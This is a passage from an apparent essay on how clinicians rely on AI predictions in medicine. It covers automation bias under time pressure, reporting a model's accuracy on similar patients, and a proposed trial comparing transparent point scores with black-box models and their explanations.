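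Time pressure makes all of this worse, because checking takes time. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors who face many tiring decisions may quickly settle into a habit of either using or ignoring the explanation. In the head CT experiment, correct advice with markings saved readers less than two seconds per scan compared with working unaided, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those readers were in a quiet room and had time to check the markings, but a doctor on a busy ward might save time by accepting or ignoring the advice without checking it.

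One remedy is to ask clinicians for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, as the *Nature Medicine* experiments suggest. This gives them something to compare with the advice but adds a step for every patient. A hospital would have to decide whether preventing errors is worth the extra time, and might use the step only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Reliability on similar patients

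Clinicians could also judge a prediction by how often the model had been right about similar patients, without knowing how it works. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when it gave a wrong prediction with high confidence. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve their decisions.

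A model's overall accuracy is the same for every patient, so it gives a doctor no reason to treat one differently from another. Suppose a model has been right about 900 of 1,000 earlier patients, but only 30 of the 50 who, like the current patient, were over 80 and had chronic lung disease. Seeing "90% accurate" encourages the doctor to accept the prediction, while seeing "right about 30 of 50 similar patients" suggests ordering another test. If doctors had seen results for similar patients, the biased model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80 would probably have looked inaccurate, even to a doctor who could not interpret the heat map.

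The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* takes this as a sign that people learn how far to rely on a system through experience with it rather than through explanations. The abstract does not describe the 272 participants as clinicians, so the results may not apply to medicine.

Estimating a model's reliability for a particular patient requires data on similar earlier patients. With 50 such patients, a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%. A narrower definition of "similar" leaves fewer patients and more uncertainty, while a broader one tends to give a figure closer to the model's overall accuracy. The hospital also needs to know those patients' outcomes, and the model must not have changed since.

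The 2HELPS2B risk table already offers a simple version of this information. But patients with the same total score may differ in ways the score leaves out, such as sedation, so a separate risk figure for sedated patients would be more useful than a finer breakdown of the points.

### The missing trial

None of these studies compared clinicians who saw a transparent model with clinicians who saw the same predictions from a black box. The experiment with sonographers came closest, but it had only ten participants and used a prototype network, most of which is opaque.

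A trial could extend the comparison suggested earlier for measuring trust. Researchers would train a point score and a boosted ensemble on the same records and select patients for whom the two models predict the same risk after rounding. One group of clinicians would see only the risk, another would see the risk with the score's items and points, and a third would see the risk with a SHAP chart of the ensemble.

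Another group could receive a deliberately faulty explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) shuffled the inputs and their contributions for ten cases without telling the clinicians. If a meaningless explanation changed decisions as much as a genuine one, reassurance would account for the effect better than understanding would.

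The wrong predictions should include at least two kinds. Some should result from an error that the transparent model exposes, such as when software misclassifies electrical noise as a burst of brain activity and adds 2 points. A clinician who sees the items could compare them with the EEG and correct the total. Others should result from something the model does not consider, such as sedation that suppresses the patient's discharges. Seeing the items would probably help much less in these cases.

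Such a trial would need far more participants than most studies so far have had. Suppose clinicians accept half of the wrong predictions from a black box, and a transparent model would reduce this to 40%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power requires about 385 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each clinician judged four such cases, and decisions by the same person were moderately correlated (0.2), each group would need about 155 clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues recruited enough clinicians for two groups of that size, so the trial is feasible.

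A hospital could run a simpler experiment during normal work. The reports in Texas already contained the seizure score, the risk and the recommended monitoring time. Half of the wards, chosen at random, could receive only those three items, while the others also saw which findings contributed points to the score. Researchers would record how long monitoring continued, why staff extended it, and how many seizures they missed.
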